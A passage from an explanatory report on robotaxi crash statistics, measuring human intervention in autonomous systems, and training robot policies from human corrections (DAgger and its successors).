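The cars also changed along the way. Strictly, a software update resets the count to zero, because the earlier clean trials tested a program the company no longer uses. A company that updates its robot every two weeks and tests it on 200 tasks a day would never get past 2,800 trials of any one version, enough to claim about one failure in 930 tasks.

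Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. It argues that splitting them would leave too few for reliable statistics, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that researchers also pool data from different manufacturers when they study automatic braking. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the fleet's record so far, but the pooled data is weaker evidence about the next release, which might handle cones better and school buses worse. To assess a new release, Waymo relies on the checks it runs beforehand.

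After an update, a company could give old trials less weight, rather than counting them fully or discarding them, and rerun the situations the update is most likely to affect. It should do the same when it changes its staffing, because doubling the number of robots per operator changes *d* and *r* even if the software stays the same.

### Why an intervention is not a failure

Once a person has helped, nobody can see what the agent would have done alone, so *p* can't be read directly from the number of interventions.

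In the example, people intervene in 7.75% of all tasks, made up of 4.75% that the agent would have failed and 3% that it would not have. The rate would also be 7.75% with an agent that would fail only 1% of tasks and cautious staff who step in needlessly on 6.8%. Someone who sees only this rate can't tell the two systems apart, although the first agent is five times as likely to fail as the second.

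Even a well-documented case can be hard to classify. It is unclear whether the Waymo in Austin would have stayed behind the school bus without the operator's "No". If so, the intervention was needless and spoiled a task that was going well; if not, it was a failed rescue.

When a Waymo car resolves its own help request before anyone answers, the request clearly wasn't a failure. A company could collect more evidence of this kind by deliberately delaying help where delay is harmless, though it should not do so in dangerous situations, such as when a car is on a railway crossing. A warehouse might leave a random one in 20 help requests unanswered for two minutes and record how many robots recover by themselves.

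For dangerous situations, engineers can replay the scene in simulation. They start from the recorded moment just before the person stepped in and let the agent continue without help. Because small differences can change the outcome, they repeat this many times with slight variations. If the simulated agent fails in 60 runs out of 100, the real one probably needed the help.

Replay becomes less reliable the longer the simulated agent acts differently from the real one. If the real car waited but the simulated car creeps forward, a cyclist in the recording will ride straight through it, because she was reacting to a car that stood still. Engineers can replace her with a simulated cyclist who reacts, but then the result depends on their guess about how she would behave. They also have to generate camera images from positions where the car never was. For a robot folding laundry, the simulator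 has to model accurately how the cloth moves.

A replay also can't include what the sensors never recorded. If a delivery robot's sensors didn't detect the glass wall of a bus shelter, the wall may be missing from the simulation too, and the simulated robot will drive through it without registering a collision.

Simulation can still be used to test situations that nobody could test on a road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Both results depend on Waymo's own simulator, but the second is more impressive because a car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights will rarely start a fatal crash.

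### Robotaxi crash rates

The best reliability figures for any hybrid system measure safety, and nearly all of them are for Waymo, because it is the only robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate.

For its own comparison, Waymo counts its crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, regardless of fault. It calculates the human crash rate from police records and traffic estimates for the same areas. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury crash rate upward, because NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police.

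Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers. Robotaxi companies have to report scrapes that an ordinary driver would ignore, so the researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of them to the police. Waymos with no human driver were involved in 64 of these reportable crashes, over about 50 million miles.

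| Source | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Waymo | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo | Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Reportable to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Reportable, with injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

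The plausible range for the 68% reduction is 60% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and the Austin data included only two Waymo crashes.

Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. The study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers, and 86% and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models. Because claims depend partly on who was liable, they come closer to measuring the crashes that the cars caused.

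### What the critics can and can't explain away

Estimates of Waymo's safety advantage depend on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo weights its figure towards the busy streets where its cars drive and adds unreported crashes. The IIHS figure covers only police-reported crashes across a wider region that includes Oakland. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is about 76% lower than the human rate with the IIHS benchmark and crash definition, and 90% lower with Waymo's method. The advantage holds under both methods, but its exact size isn't well established.

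Waymo should be more careful with its publicity. In September 2026, it announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. It calculated this number by subtracting its actual injury crashes from the number it would expect from human drivers, assuming one injured person per crash. The result is a central estimate, but "at least" presents it as a minimum. By rough arithmetic, leaving out the correction for unreported crashes would lower the estimate to about 510 people and the estimated reduction in injury crashes from 82% to 74%.

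Empty cars also affect the comparison, because they have nobody inside to hurt. In the preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared driverless crashes from all companies with a national sample of human ones. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes, 44% of those with an occupied driverless car and 66% of the human crashes. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injures someone, but that figure doesn't apply to Waymo's lower crash rate. Waymo also points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its airbag crashes are down by as much as its injury crashes.

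Both comparisons rely on Waymo for the mileage and the crash reports, and the written crash descriptions omit some details. Jang had a language model judge from the descriptions alone which crashes people would report to the police. The model judged that people would not report 18% of the crashes in which an airbag had deployed, because the descriptions didn't mention the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided this problem by counting every crash with a recorded airbag deployment.

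The average human crash rate is also a modest standard because it includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues write that a lower rate does not make a robotaxi "safe". Waymo has compared its software in simulation with an attentive, sober driver, but it can't calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers. In the IIHS data, human-driven vehicles were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's vehicles would have been in about six by June 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes two from that period, one in San Francisco and one in Arizona, and Waymo did not appear to be at fault in either. If those were the only two, the result is encouraging, but a fleet with the human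 rate would have two or fewer about 6% of the time by chance. Waymo also says it hasn't driven enough miles for this comparison.

Crash counts without mileage can make a growing fleet look as if it is becoming less safe. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County more than tripled, from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, but Waymo was also putting more cars on the road. Of the 186 crashes so far in 2026, 82 happened while the Waymo was stopped. Some of those cars may have been waiting for an operator, but the figures don't show how many.

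### The human share of the crash record

All these studies measure the software and its human support together. Operators could advise the cars, crews could collect them, and managers could suspend the service in a storm. Since an operator can't respond in time to prevent a sudden collision, the software is probably the main reason for the low crash rate. But nobody has published a crash rate for the same cars without human help, and outsiders can't estimate one because the companies refuse to disclose how often the cars get help.

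The federal crash reports can't separate the two either. For cars with nobody at the wheel, Waymo lists the driver type as "none", while Cruise listed it as "remote", although both companies used remote helpers. Jang found that 455 of the 456 crashes listed as "none" from 2021 to 2024 were Waymo's. The "remote" label also doesn't show whether the remote person was driving or only giving advice.

Even tow records mix crash severity with failure to complete the trip. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the robotaxi needed a tow and 159 in which the other party did. Companies also tow cars that are barely damaged but can't resume driving by themselves, and a researcher who uses tows to measure severity will mistake these cases for bad crashes.

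Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo, so it misses some of the harm that a human fallback could cause or prevent. It leaves out a collision between two other drivers who are steering around a Waymo that is waiting for an answer. It also leaves out delays to an ambulance on a blocked street, and cases where a Waymo passes a school bus without hitting anyone. A city that wants to know about these harms has to look at stoppages, traffic violations and emergency calls.

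### A reliability statement worth believing

A delivery company could put an honest statement on a single page. With invented numbers, it might read:

From January to March, customers in two cities placed 63,000 orders. The company turned away 3,000, mostly because of ice. Of the 60,000 it accepted, 220 failed, or 0.37% (95% interval: 0.32% to 0.42%). A failed order arrived over 30 minutes late, went to the wrong address or never arrived. People helped with 7.8% of orders. The robots injured nobody, which is consistent with a true rate of up to one injury in 20,000 orders. On the worst day, when a mobile network broke down, 31 of 600 orders failed. These figures are for software version 8, with one operator on duty for every 20 robots.

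This covers all four quantities and gives the number of orders behind each percentage. It lists the worst day separately because the average would hide it. The company should set its definition of failure before the quarter begins, and an outside auditor should check a random sample of the logs. Otherwise the company could cancel and refund every order whose robot got stuck, then leave those orders out of the count.

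Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require robotaxi companies to also report their mileage, by month and place. They want crash reports to state whether the software, a person in the car or a remote operator was in control just before impact, and to separate remote driving from remote assistance. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion.

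A reliability statement also needs an expiry date. If the delivery company moves to one operator for every 40 robots in April, its figures from January to March no longer describe the service it sells.

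## How human corrections are turned into training

People who see remote help as temporary expect engineers to train the policy on recordings of human takeovers until it rarely needs help. How much the policy learns depends on which parts of each recording the engineers use and on whether the remote operator acted correctly.

### One rescue in the log

Suppose a home robot has to put a mug on a drying rack, and its log records ten rows a second. At 12 seconds, its fingers miss the handle and start pushing the mug towards the edge of the table. A remote operator takes over at 14 seconds. For two seconds she barely moves the arm while she gets used to its position. She then lifts the fingers clear, grasps the handle, puts the mug on the rack and hands back control at 24 seconds. The robot withdraws its arm, and the task ends successfully at 30 seconds.

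These are six of the log's 300 rows:

| Time | What the camera shows | Policy's proposed action | Operator's action | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 s | Fingers approaching the mug | Forward 1 cm | None | Policy |
| 13.9 s | Fingers pushing the mug | Forward 1 cm | None | Policy |
| 15.0 s | Fingers against the mug | Forward 1 cm | Hold still | Operator |
| 17.0 s | Fingers against the mug | Forward 1 cm | Up 1 cm | Operator |
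| 21.0 s | Fingers above the handle | Down 1 cm | Down 1 cm | Operator |
| 27.0 s | Mug on the rack | Back 1 cm | None | Policy |

The simplest rule keeps only the 100 rows in which the operator was in control. Each row becomes a training example that pairs what the robot's sensors recorded with what the operator did. The row at 17.0 seconds trains the policy to raise its fingers when they are pressed against the mug. The row at 21.0 seconds adds little, because the policy would have done the same thing as the operator. The row at 15.0 seconds trains the policy to hesitate, which is undesirable.

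The log can also pair an action with the wrong picture. If the video takes 0.3 seconds to reach the operator, her action at 17.0 seconds responds to a picture from 16.7 seconds or earlier, so engineers have to match each action to the picture she was looking at. She may also have used information the policy doesn't receive, such as the view from a second camera in the kitchen, in which case the policy is trained to copy her decision without the information behind it.

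### Why copying demonstrations fails in long tasks

Instead of using the rescues, a company could record more people doing the whole task well and train a policy to copy them, which is called behavioural cloning. But a skilled person rarely pushes a mug towards the edge of a table, so the recordings don't show what to do after that happens. After one small mistake, the policy receives an image unlike those it was trained on, which makes another mistake more likely.

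Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Let *T* be the number of steps in the task and *ε* the policy's error rate in the situations that the expert encounters. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

policy's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + *ε* × *T*².

The square arises because a mistake is possible at each of the *T* steps, and each mistake can spoil up to *T* further steps. Suppose the policy errs once in 1,000 steps and never recovers. On average, it would spoil about 41 steps of a 300-step task and about 149 steps of a 600-step task, nearly four times as many. Some tasks do allow no recovery, but in many others a robot can drift slightly off course and return by luck.

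### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which collects the missing situations by letting the policy make its own mistakes:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and engineers train a first policy to copy the demonstrations.
2. The policy attempts the task, and the system records every situation it gets into.
3. The expert states what they would have done in each of those situations.
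4. The engineers add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that does best in a test.

In early rounds, the expert may also control a randomly chosen share of the steps, because a poor first policy gets into situations that later policies will never reach.

The limit for DAgger grows with *T* instead of its square:

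policy's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + *u* × *T* × *ε* + a constant.

Here *ε* is the error rate of the best single policy across all the situations collected. The new term, *u*, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If an expert can always repair a mistake within about five steps, *u* is about 5. With the same error rate as before, the middle term is 1.5 steps for a 300-step task and 3 steps for a 600-step task.

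But if the mug falls and breaks, no expert can repair the mistake. Then *u* can be as large as *T*, and DAgger's limit is no better than behavioural cloning's. The method should therefore help most when people can undo mistakes, and least when they can't, as with crashes and deleted files.

The proof also assumes that the number of training rounds grows roughly with *u* × *T*, which is 1,500 in this example, and that each round includes unlimited practice runs. The robot experiments below used ten rounds or fewer. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that DAgger's bounds depend on such assumptions and don't guarantee good performance with a finite amount of data. The bounds give a reason to expect corrections to help more than extra demonstrations, but a company can't use them to work out how many corrections it needs.

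### Letting the person decide when to step in

In DAgger, the expert labels actions without being fully in control, which is awkward for a task like driving. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people steer well only when they can feel the car respond. If their steering has no effect, or control switches back and forth at random, the car seems to respond late and they start to overcorrect, so the policy learns from bad steering.

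In HG-DAgger (the letters stand for "human-gated"), a person watches the policy, takes over when it enters an unsafe situation and keeps control until they hand it back. Only the rows recorded under their control enter the training data, as in the mug example. Training then looks for the policy that minimises

the sum, over those rows and the original demonstrations, of the difference between the policy's action and the person's.

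Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a driving task in which a car had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Each method started with 10,000 rows of demonstrations and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the HG-DAgger policy learned faster than the others and left the road or hit a car less often. The DAgger policy became unstable in the later rounds, when the expert had less control, and the researchers suspect that the apparent lag had worsened the expert's steering.

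HG-DAgger collected fewer rows in its last round because the policy seldom needed help by then. This is good for the operator, but it makes corrections scarcer as the policy improves. The remaining mistakes are likely to be rare, and a company may need a large fleet to record enough of them.

Kelly and colleagues warn that the method is unsuitable where a person cannot quickly recognise and react to danger, which rules it out for many sudden hazards when the operator is remote. The method also needs someone to watch the agent, whereas most robotaxi operators wait for a request. A company can still train the agent to copy what the operator does after a request, but it will collect no corrections for mistakes the agent didn't detect.

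*BlenDAgger* (2026) lists later versions of HG-DAgger that change how often training uses each kind of data, add a second policy to the first, or let the person push the robot instead of taking over.

### Learning from the moment of takeover

In a working hybrid system, nearly every recorded task ends in success because a person takes over the ones that are failing. The robot's bad actions therefore can't be identified from the final outcome, but they can be identified from when the person took over.

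Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, use this clue in a system called Sirius. They sort rows into four classes: full demonstrations, ordinary robot actions, human interventions, and robot actions just before an intervention. Training then maximises the average of

*w* × log π(*a* | *o*),

where π(*a* | *o*) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action *a* after the observation *o*, and *w* is the weight of the row's class. Interventions get a high weight because they cover the situations the robot finds hardest. The rows just before a takeover get a low weight because the person evidently thought the robot was about to fail.

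The weights matter because corrections are usually a small part of the data. If corrections make up 5% of the rows and each counts ten times as much as a non-correction row, they supply about 34% of the total weight.

Liu and colleagues report success rates 8% higher than the best earlier methods on two simulated tasks and 27% higher on two real-robot tasks. They could also discard 85% of the stored data without making the policy worse, which suggests that most of a robot's routine successes add little to what it has already learned.

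Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, go further and make the takeover itself the lesson. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties instead of copying. The reward is −1 for the robot's last action before a takeover and 0 for every other action, and training maximises the expected value of

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …,

where *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and *γ* is slightly less than 1, so that distant penalties count for less. The policy learns to avoid situations that lead to takeovers. The person doesn't have to correct the robot well, provided that they tend to step in after it has acted badly.

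One example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Copying the driver teaches the car to brake at the last moment, while penalising the takeover teaches it not to get so close. In the mug example, the penalty falls at about 14 seconds. If the discount factor *γ* is 0.99, the missed grasp two seconds earlier still receives about 82% of the penalty.

This works less well when the robot stops and waits for help. If the operator arrives 40 seconds after the request, most of the penalty falls on the time the robot spent correctly standing still, and less than 2% reaches the original mistake. Engineers could apply the penalty from the time of the request instead, but if the policy decides when to request help, that would train it not to request help.

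Luo and colleagues report that their method did two to three times as well on average as the best versions of DAgger, and that the gap widened when the people or programs making the corrections were worse. Most of these tests used simulated experts, and a later experiment with real people was much less favourable to the method.

### Backing up before trying again

In most methods, a correction is meant to move the task forward. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has the operator first return the robot to a familiar situation. In the mug example, she does this by lifting the robot's fingers clear. She then completes the part of the task that was going wrong, and the practice run ends.

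They call the first part "recovery" and the second "correction". Recovery may undo progress, but it is often easier to learn than the task itself. For example, a robot can hold its fingers in many places above a mug but has to grip the handle quite precisely. A robot that can recover gets several attempts. If each attempt independently has a 60% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 93.6%. Retrying only helps when a failed attempt does no harm.

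Ordinary demonstrations contain few recoveries. In a sample from DROID, a widely used collection of robot recordings, Hu and colleagues found recoveries in only 3.68% of the episodes.

The training objective is unchanged, so the policy still learns to copy recorded actions. The data include the demonstrations, the operator's recoveries and corrections, and any run that the robot completes without help. Each practice run ends after the first rescue because later situations would depend partly on what the person did, and the policy might never reach them alone. A company can't abandon a customer's laundry halfway, but it could finish the job and leave any later rescues out of the data.

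In the best-known result, the robot hung a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials after training on 5 hours of data. An earlier system had reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours, but the two groups used different equipment, so the comparison is rough. Hu and colleagues made a fairer comparison in their own laboratory and found that their method needed at most half as much data as ordinary demonstrations. That is still a large saving when people have to produce all the data.

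### Learning a small adjustment

Retraining a large policy on a few dozen corrections can be expensive, and it may damage skills the policy already has. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compliant Residual DAgger*, leave the original policy alone and train a small second one to adjust it:

robot's action = original policy's action + learned adjustment.

To collect the data, a person holds a handle on the robot's arm and pushes gently while the original policy continues to run. The second policy learns to predict the displacement the person applied and the force the robot should feel. Training minimises the difference between its predictions and the recording. Where the person made no correction, the target displacement is zero. Without these examples, the second policy might adjust movements that were already right. The researchers also train more often on the moments just after a correction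 begins, because they show most clearly what was wrong.

The robot had to stand books up on a shelf and fit a belt around two pulleys. The original policy for each task was trained on 150 demonstrations. The researchers report that using about 50 recordings of corrections improved the success rate by over 50% on both tasks, in 20 trials each. Retraining or adjusting the whole policy with the same data worked less well.

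This person was standing beside the robot and could feel its movements through the handle. A remote operator with a joystick would have to judge the forces from video, so the robot may learn less from the same number of remote corrections. The result still fits the finding from ByteDance's work on robot hands that small corrections were the most useful for training.

The methods would use the mug recording differently:

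| Method | Rows it uses | What it learns from them |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | The operator's 100 | To copy the operator |
| Sirius | All 300 | To copy the operator most, and the moments before 14 seconds least |
| RLIF | All 300 | To avoid actions that lead to a takeover |
| RaC | The operator's 100 | To back away from the mug, then grasp it |
| Compliant Residual DAgger | Needs a gentle push instead of a takeover | How far to adjust each movement, often by zero |

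### How often the person is right

HG-DAgger copies whatever the person did. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested how good those actions are. Eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated robot on three tasks while it learned. A separately trained program scored both the people's and the robot's actions by estimating how close each one brought the robot to success.

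The person's action scored better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. After a typical corrective action, the task needed 3.16 times as many steps as after the best available action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. People therefore did worse when correcting a robot than when doing the task from the start, perhaps because they had to begin from an awkward position they hadn't chosen.

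In 30.1% of the takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than before. Some of these may have been useful retreats of the kind Hu and colleagues recommend. The scoring program rates each position as if the robot would act almost perfectly from there, so it would give a lower score to a retreat that helps an ordinary robot. The program may also misjudge methods it never learned. Teegavarapu and colleagues note that people sometimes solved the task differently from the final policy, for example by grasping an object from the other side. Both grasps can work, but a policy that copies a mixture of the two may reach for a point between them.

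The participants also tended to step in after the robot had made no progress for a while, rather than at its first bad action. This weakens any method that treats only the last moment before a takeover as the mistake, because the robot may have gone wrong several seconds earlier.

The researchers' own method, Q-OIL, treats a correction as something worth trying. It gives each human action a small bonus on top of the reward for finishing the task, and adds a weak incentive to copy. The bonus creates an obvious danger. If the value of being rescued spread back to the moments before the rescue, the robot would learn that getting into trouble pays. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of value:

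- task value = task reward + *γ* × task value of the next situation
- optimistic value = task reward + bonus + *γ* × task value of the next situation

The policy follows the optimistic value, but the task value excludes the bonus, so the bonus can't spread back to earlier states. As the person steps in less often, the bonus affects training less.

Four people then supervised simulated robots that learned by six methods, including versions of Q-OIL. Q-OIL learned best. HG-DAgger made some progress but copied too many poor actions, and RLIF failed to learn in the time allowed. This contradicts the strong results that Luo and colleagues reported for RLIF, though each group was testing its own method and the later test allowed only 8,000 or 12,000 practice steps. On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in half of 30 trials, while a method that combined copying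 with ordinary rewards never succeeded.

When Teegavarapu and colleagues used a perfect simulated expert, HG-DAgger was competitive again. Simple copying is therefore reasonable for a company with very good operators and an easy control system. A company should check that it meets both conditions before it trains on every rescue, especially rescues made when requests were piling up and operators were rushing.

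### Awkward takeovers on a humanoid robot

Corrections are even harder on a humanoid robot, whose operator has to control a whole body and two hands. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and several universities, reports that even a skilled operator who takes over often hesitates or pulls back a hand before making progress, while trying to match the robot's pose using a headset and motion-capture equipment. It calls this the "adaptation" stage and separates it from the useful "recovery" stage that follows.

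HG-DAgger did worse than the policy trained only on demonstrations at both tasks tested, wiping handwriting off a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster. The robot often hesitated the way the operators had. Training a robot to copy every correction can therefore make it worse.

*ROVE* instead learns to estimate how well the task is going. The system subtracts 1 for each step, so faster runs score higher, and another 500 if the robot fails alone. When a person takes over, it subtracts the 500 at the end of the adaptation stage, which is at 16 seconds in the mug example. The mug robot records ten rows a second, so the estimate at 15 seconds, with the penalty still to come, would be about −650. If the penalty came at the takeover itself, that estimate would be about −150, and the operator's hesitation would look like part of a successful rescue.

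The recordings mix good and bad behaviour, so an average would underestimate what the robot can achieve. Training therefore minimises

|*τ* − *k*| × (observed value − estimate)²,

where *k* is 1 if the observed value is below the estimate and 0 otherwise. If *τ* is 0.9, for example, a result that is better than expected counts nine times as much as one that is equally far below. The researchers then label the 30% of movements with the highest scores as good and the rest as bad. The policy learns from both kinds, and at work it favours the movements it associates with the "good" label.

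Over three rounds, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% with the toaster. These figures are imprecise because they come from 20 and 30 trials respectively, but the gains are large. The evidence for the timing of the penalty is weaker. With otherwise identical settings, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover cut success from 65% to 50%, a difference of only three trials in 20. The reasoning behind the later penalty is still convincing, because the policy trained by HG-DAgger hesitated as one would expect.

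### Route suggestions, answers and clicks

In all these experiments, people move the robot directly, so the results provide little evidence about remote assistance. If an operator draws a path and the car drives it, the log contains one human decision followed by hundreds of the car's own movements. The operator is never in control, so HG-DAgger's rule would keep no rows.

Each training example pairs the scene at the time of the request, and any paths the car had considered, with the path the operator chose. Training on these examples can improve the car's choice of path but not its steering. In some ways this method is closer to the original DAgger, in which the expert labels a situation without controlling the machine. The objection that people need to feel the car respond matters much less here, because the car is usually standing still and the operator has time to think.

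The log should also record whether the car followed the suggested path. If the car rejected the path because of a cyclist, or changed it on the way, a good outcome doesn't prove that the suggestion was good. In Lin and colleagues' work on automatic corrections for robot arms, a program chooses between whole behaviours, such as letting the policy continue or moving the arm towards a path from a successful demonstration. It scores each choice by the rewards earned while the behaviour runs, minus a penalty for using assistance and for taking a long time. Engineers could score an operator's suggested path in the same way.

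A yes-or-no answer contains less information. An operator's approval of a proposed manoeuvre shows that it was acceptable, while a rejection, like RLIF's penalty, shows that it was wrong but not what the car should do instead.

When the operator answers a factual question, the answer becomes a label for training the car's perception software, so a mistake can do lasting damage. If a company trained on the operator's wrong "No" about the Austin school bus, it would teach its cars to disregard flashing lights and extended stop arms. The usual training penalty is −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the software assigned to the operator's answer. If the software was 95% sure that the signals were active, the penalty for a wrong "No" would be nearly 60 times as large as for a correct "Yes", and the wrong answer would therefore change the software more.

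Unlike the operator, engineers have time to watch what happened next and see whether children boarded the bus or the stop arms folded away. A company should use this evidence to verify every operator answer that contradicts the car's output before adding it to the training data.

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger to handle both continuous movements and the discrete choices that software agents make, such as which button to press. A training example could pair the page on the screen with the person's click, but the page often doesn't show why the person clicked. Suppose a user takes over and moves a hotel booking from Saturday to Friday. The agent can learn to compare prices if Friday was cheaper, but if her sister had just phoned to change the plan, it might learn only to prefer Fridays. Engineers should keep such personal preferences out of the training data for other users, and store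 them for that user if she agrees.

Privacy protections can also leave a gap in the log. OpenAI took no screenshots while a user controlled ChatGPT agent's browser, so the recording would show the page before and after the takeover but not the clicks in between.

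## Whether corrections reduce the need for help

Remote help is temporary only if each robot's help rate keeps falling while the robots are at work, and falls faster than the company adds robots. Showing that a policy can learn from corrections isn't enough to establish this. If a fleet grows tenfold while each robot's help rate drops by four-fifths, operators receive twice as many requests as before.

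### The optimists' case

Each rescue records a situation the policy couldn't handle and one way to resolve it. A larger fleet encounters more of these situations and produces more corrections, and every robot can run the improved policy trained on them. If each round of training halved the help rate, seven rounds would reduce it by more than 99%.

Bernt Børnich of 1X makes this argument for NEO, his company's home robot. In a podcast interview reported by Xataka, a Spanish technology site, he said that when NEO fails, an operator steps in, and the recording goes to the top of a "data pyramid" as the most valuable material for retraining. Børnich doesn't think these recordings are enough by themselves, so 1X also trains on videos of people doing tasks, some filmed from the person's own viewpoint and some from the internet.

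He also says that teleoperation "will never disappear". When he travels, he uses a NEO to attend meetings at his company, and he suggests that an operator could fix a fault at a remote site through a humanoid robot, so that no worker has to go there. Both uses are consistent with his prediction because neither is a rescue. 1X's total hours of teleoperation could therefore rise even if its robots almost never failed, so a test of his prediction should count only the sessions that began because NEO couldn't do a job alone.

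1X has a commercial reason to predict that NEO will need less help from remote operators over time. It sells the robot for $20,000, and customers will more readily let an operator control it in their home if each session makes the next one less likely. The prediction may still be right, but Xataka's account of the interview includes no figures on how often NEO needs help or how that has changed.

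### Results over several rounds

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence, a US company that develops robot policies, presented a method called RECAP and a policy named π*0.6. Its robots folded laundry, assembled boxes and made espresso. The company reported that on some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failures. Neither figure measures how often the robots needed human help. RECAP learns from demonstrations and the robot's own attempts as well as from corrections, so the gains can't be attributed to corrections alone.

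*Genie Centurion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports results for each round of training. The researchers work for AgiBot, which makes the two-armed G01 robot they used. For each task, they trained a first policy on 20 ordinary demonstrations. An operator with virtual-reality controllers then supervised the robot and took over when it failed. After every 20 recordings, the researchers retrained the policy, using only the parts in which the operator was in control. They stopped when the average score passed 0.9, where 1 means the robot completed the task every time and unfinished attempts earn partial credit.

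| Recordings so far | Sandwich | Connector | Microwave | Typing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (demonstrations only) | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 60 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 80 | 0.76 | – | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.81 | – | – | 0.95 |
| 120 | 0.91 | – | – | – |

Training on ordinary demonstrations alone gave much worse results. With the largest amounts tested (60 to 100 recordings), the scores were 0.45 on the sandwich, 0.40 on the connector, 0.55 on the microwave and 0.10 on typing.

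The gains slowed after the first round of corrections, whereas the optimists expect a steady halving. On the sandwich task, the gap to a perfect score shrank from 0.72 to 0.31 in the first round but only to 0.19 over the next three, widening slightly along the way. Wang and colleagues saw similar plateaus elsewhere and suspect that their tests were too coarse to detect small improvements. Each score came from only ten trials. Stopping at the first score above 0.9 also slightly inflates the results, because one lucky set of trials is enough to end the experiment.

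In a separate test, one operator looked after two robots making sandwiches.

| Robot's success rate | Share of recorded time needing intervention |
|---|---|
| 40% | 47% |
| 60% | 39% |
| 80% | 27% |

Failures fell by two-thirds between the first row and the last, but the need for intervention fell by only 43%. Even the best of these policies needed a person more than a quarter of the time, so one operator could support at most three such robots. Wang and colleagues also report a "collection efficiency" that rises only from 1.86 to 1.92 out of a possible 2. It measures how much robots avoided waiting for the operator, so it barely reflects how hard the operator was working.

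### Learning within the hour

In the AgiBot experiments, each round of retraining took about 16 hours. In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a system that retrains the policy while the robot is still working. Their two-armed robot received an updated policy after every five successful runs, and each session took less than an hour from the first run to the final policy. Training this quickly required eight H100s, which are expensive data-centre graphics processors.

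The robot had four tasks: inserting a screwdriver bit into a holder, folding a towel, hanging a towel and packing a metal chain into a box. After training, it attempted each task 20 times without help. On all four, it got further on average than it had with its original policy, and further than it did with a policy trained on a similar amount of extra demonstrations.

The operator was in control for only 3.69% of the training data for the screwdriver-bit task, or about 48 seconds of the 21.6 minutes recorded over 41 runs. The final policy completed 80% of the task's stages on average, compared with 67.5% for a policy trained only on the operator's movements. The robot's routine successes were therefore useful too, although with 20 attempts of two stages each, the difference is only five stages.

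But 48 seconds understates the labour. Someone also had to supervise the robot throughout the session, reset the task and confirm each success. The system discarded every failed or abandoned run, so any help given in those runs is missing from the count.

Gu and colleagues show, for the screwdriver bit only, that the operator's share of the work fell during the session, as optimists predict. They caution that the trend alone doesn't prove that learning caused it. The operator may, for example, have become more willing to let the robot recover on its own.

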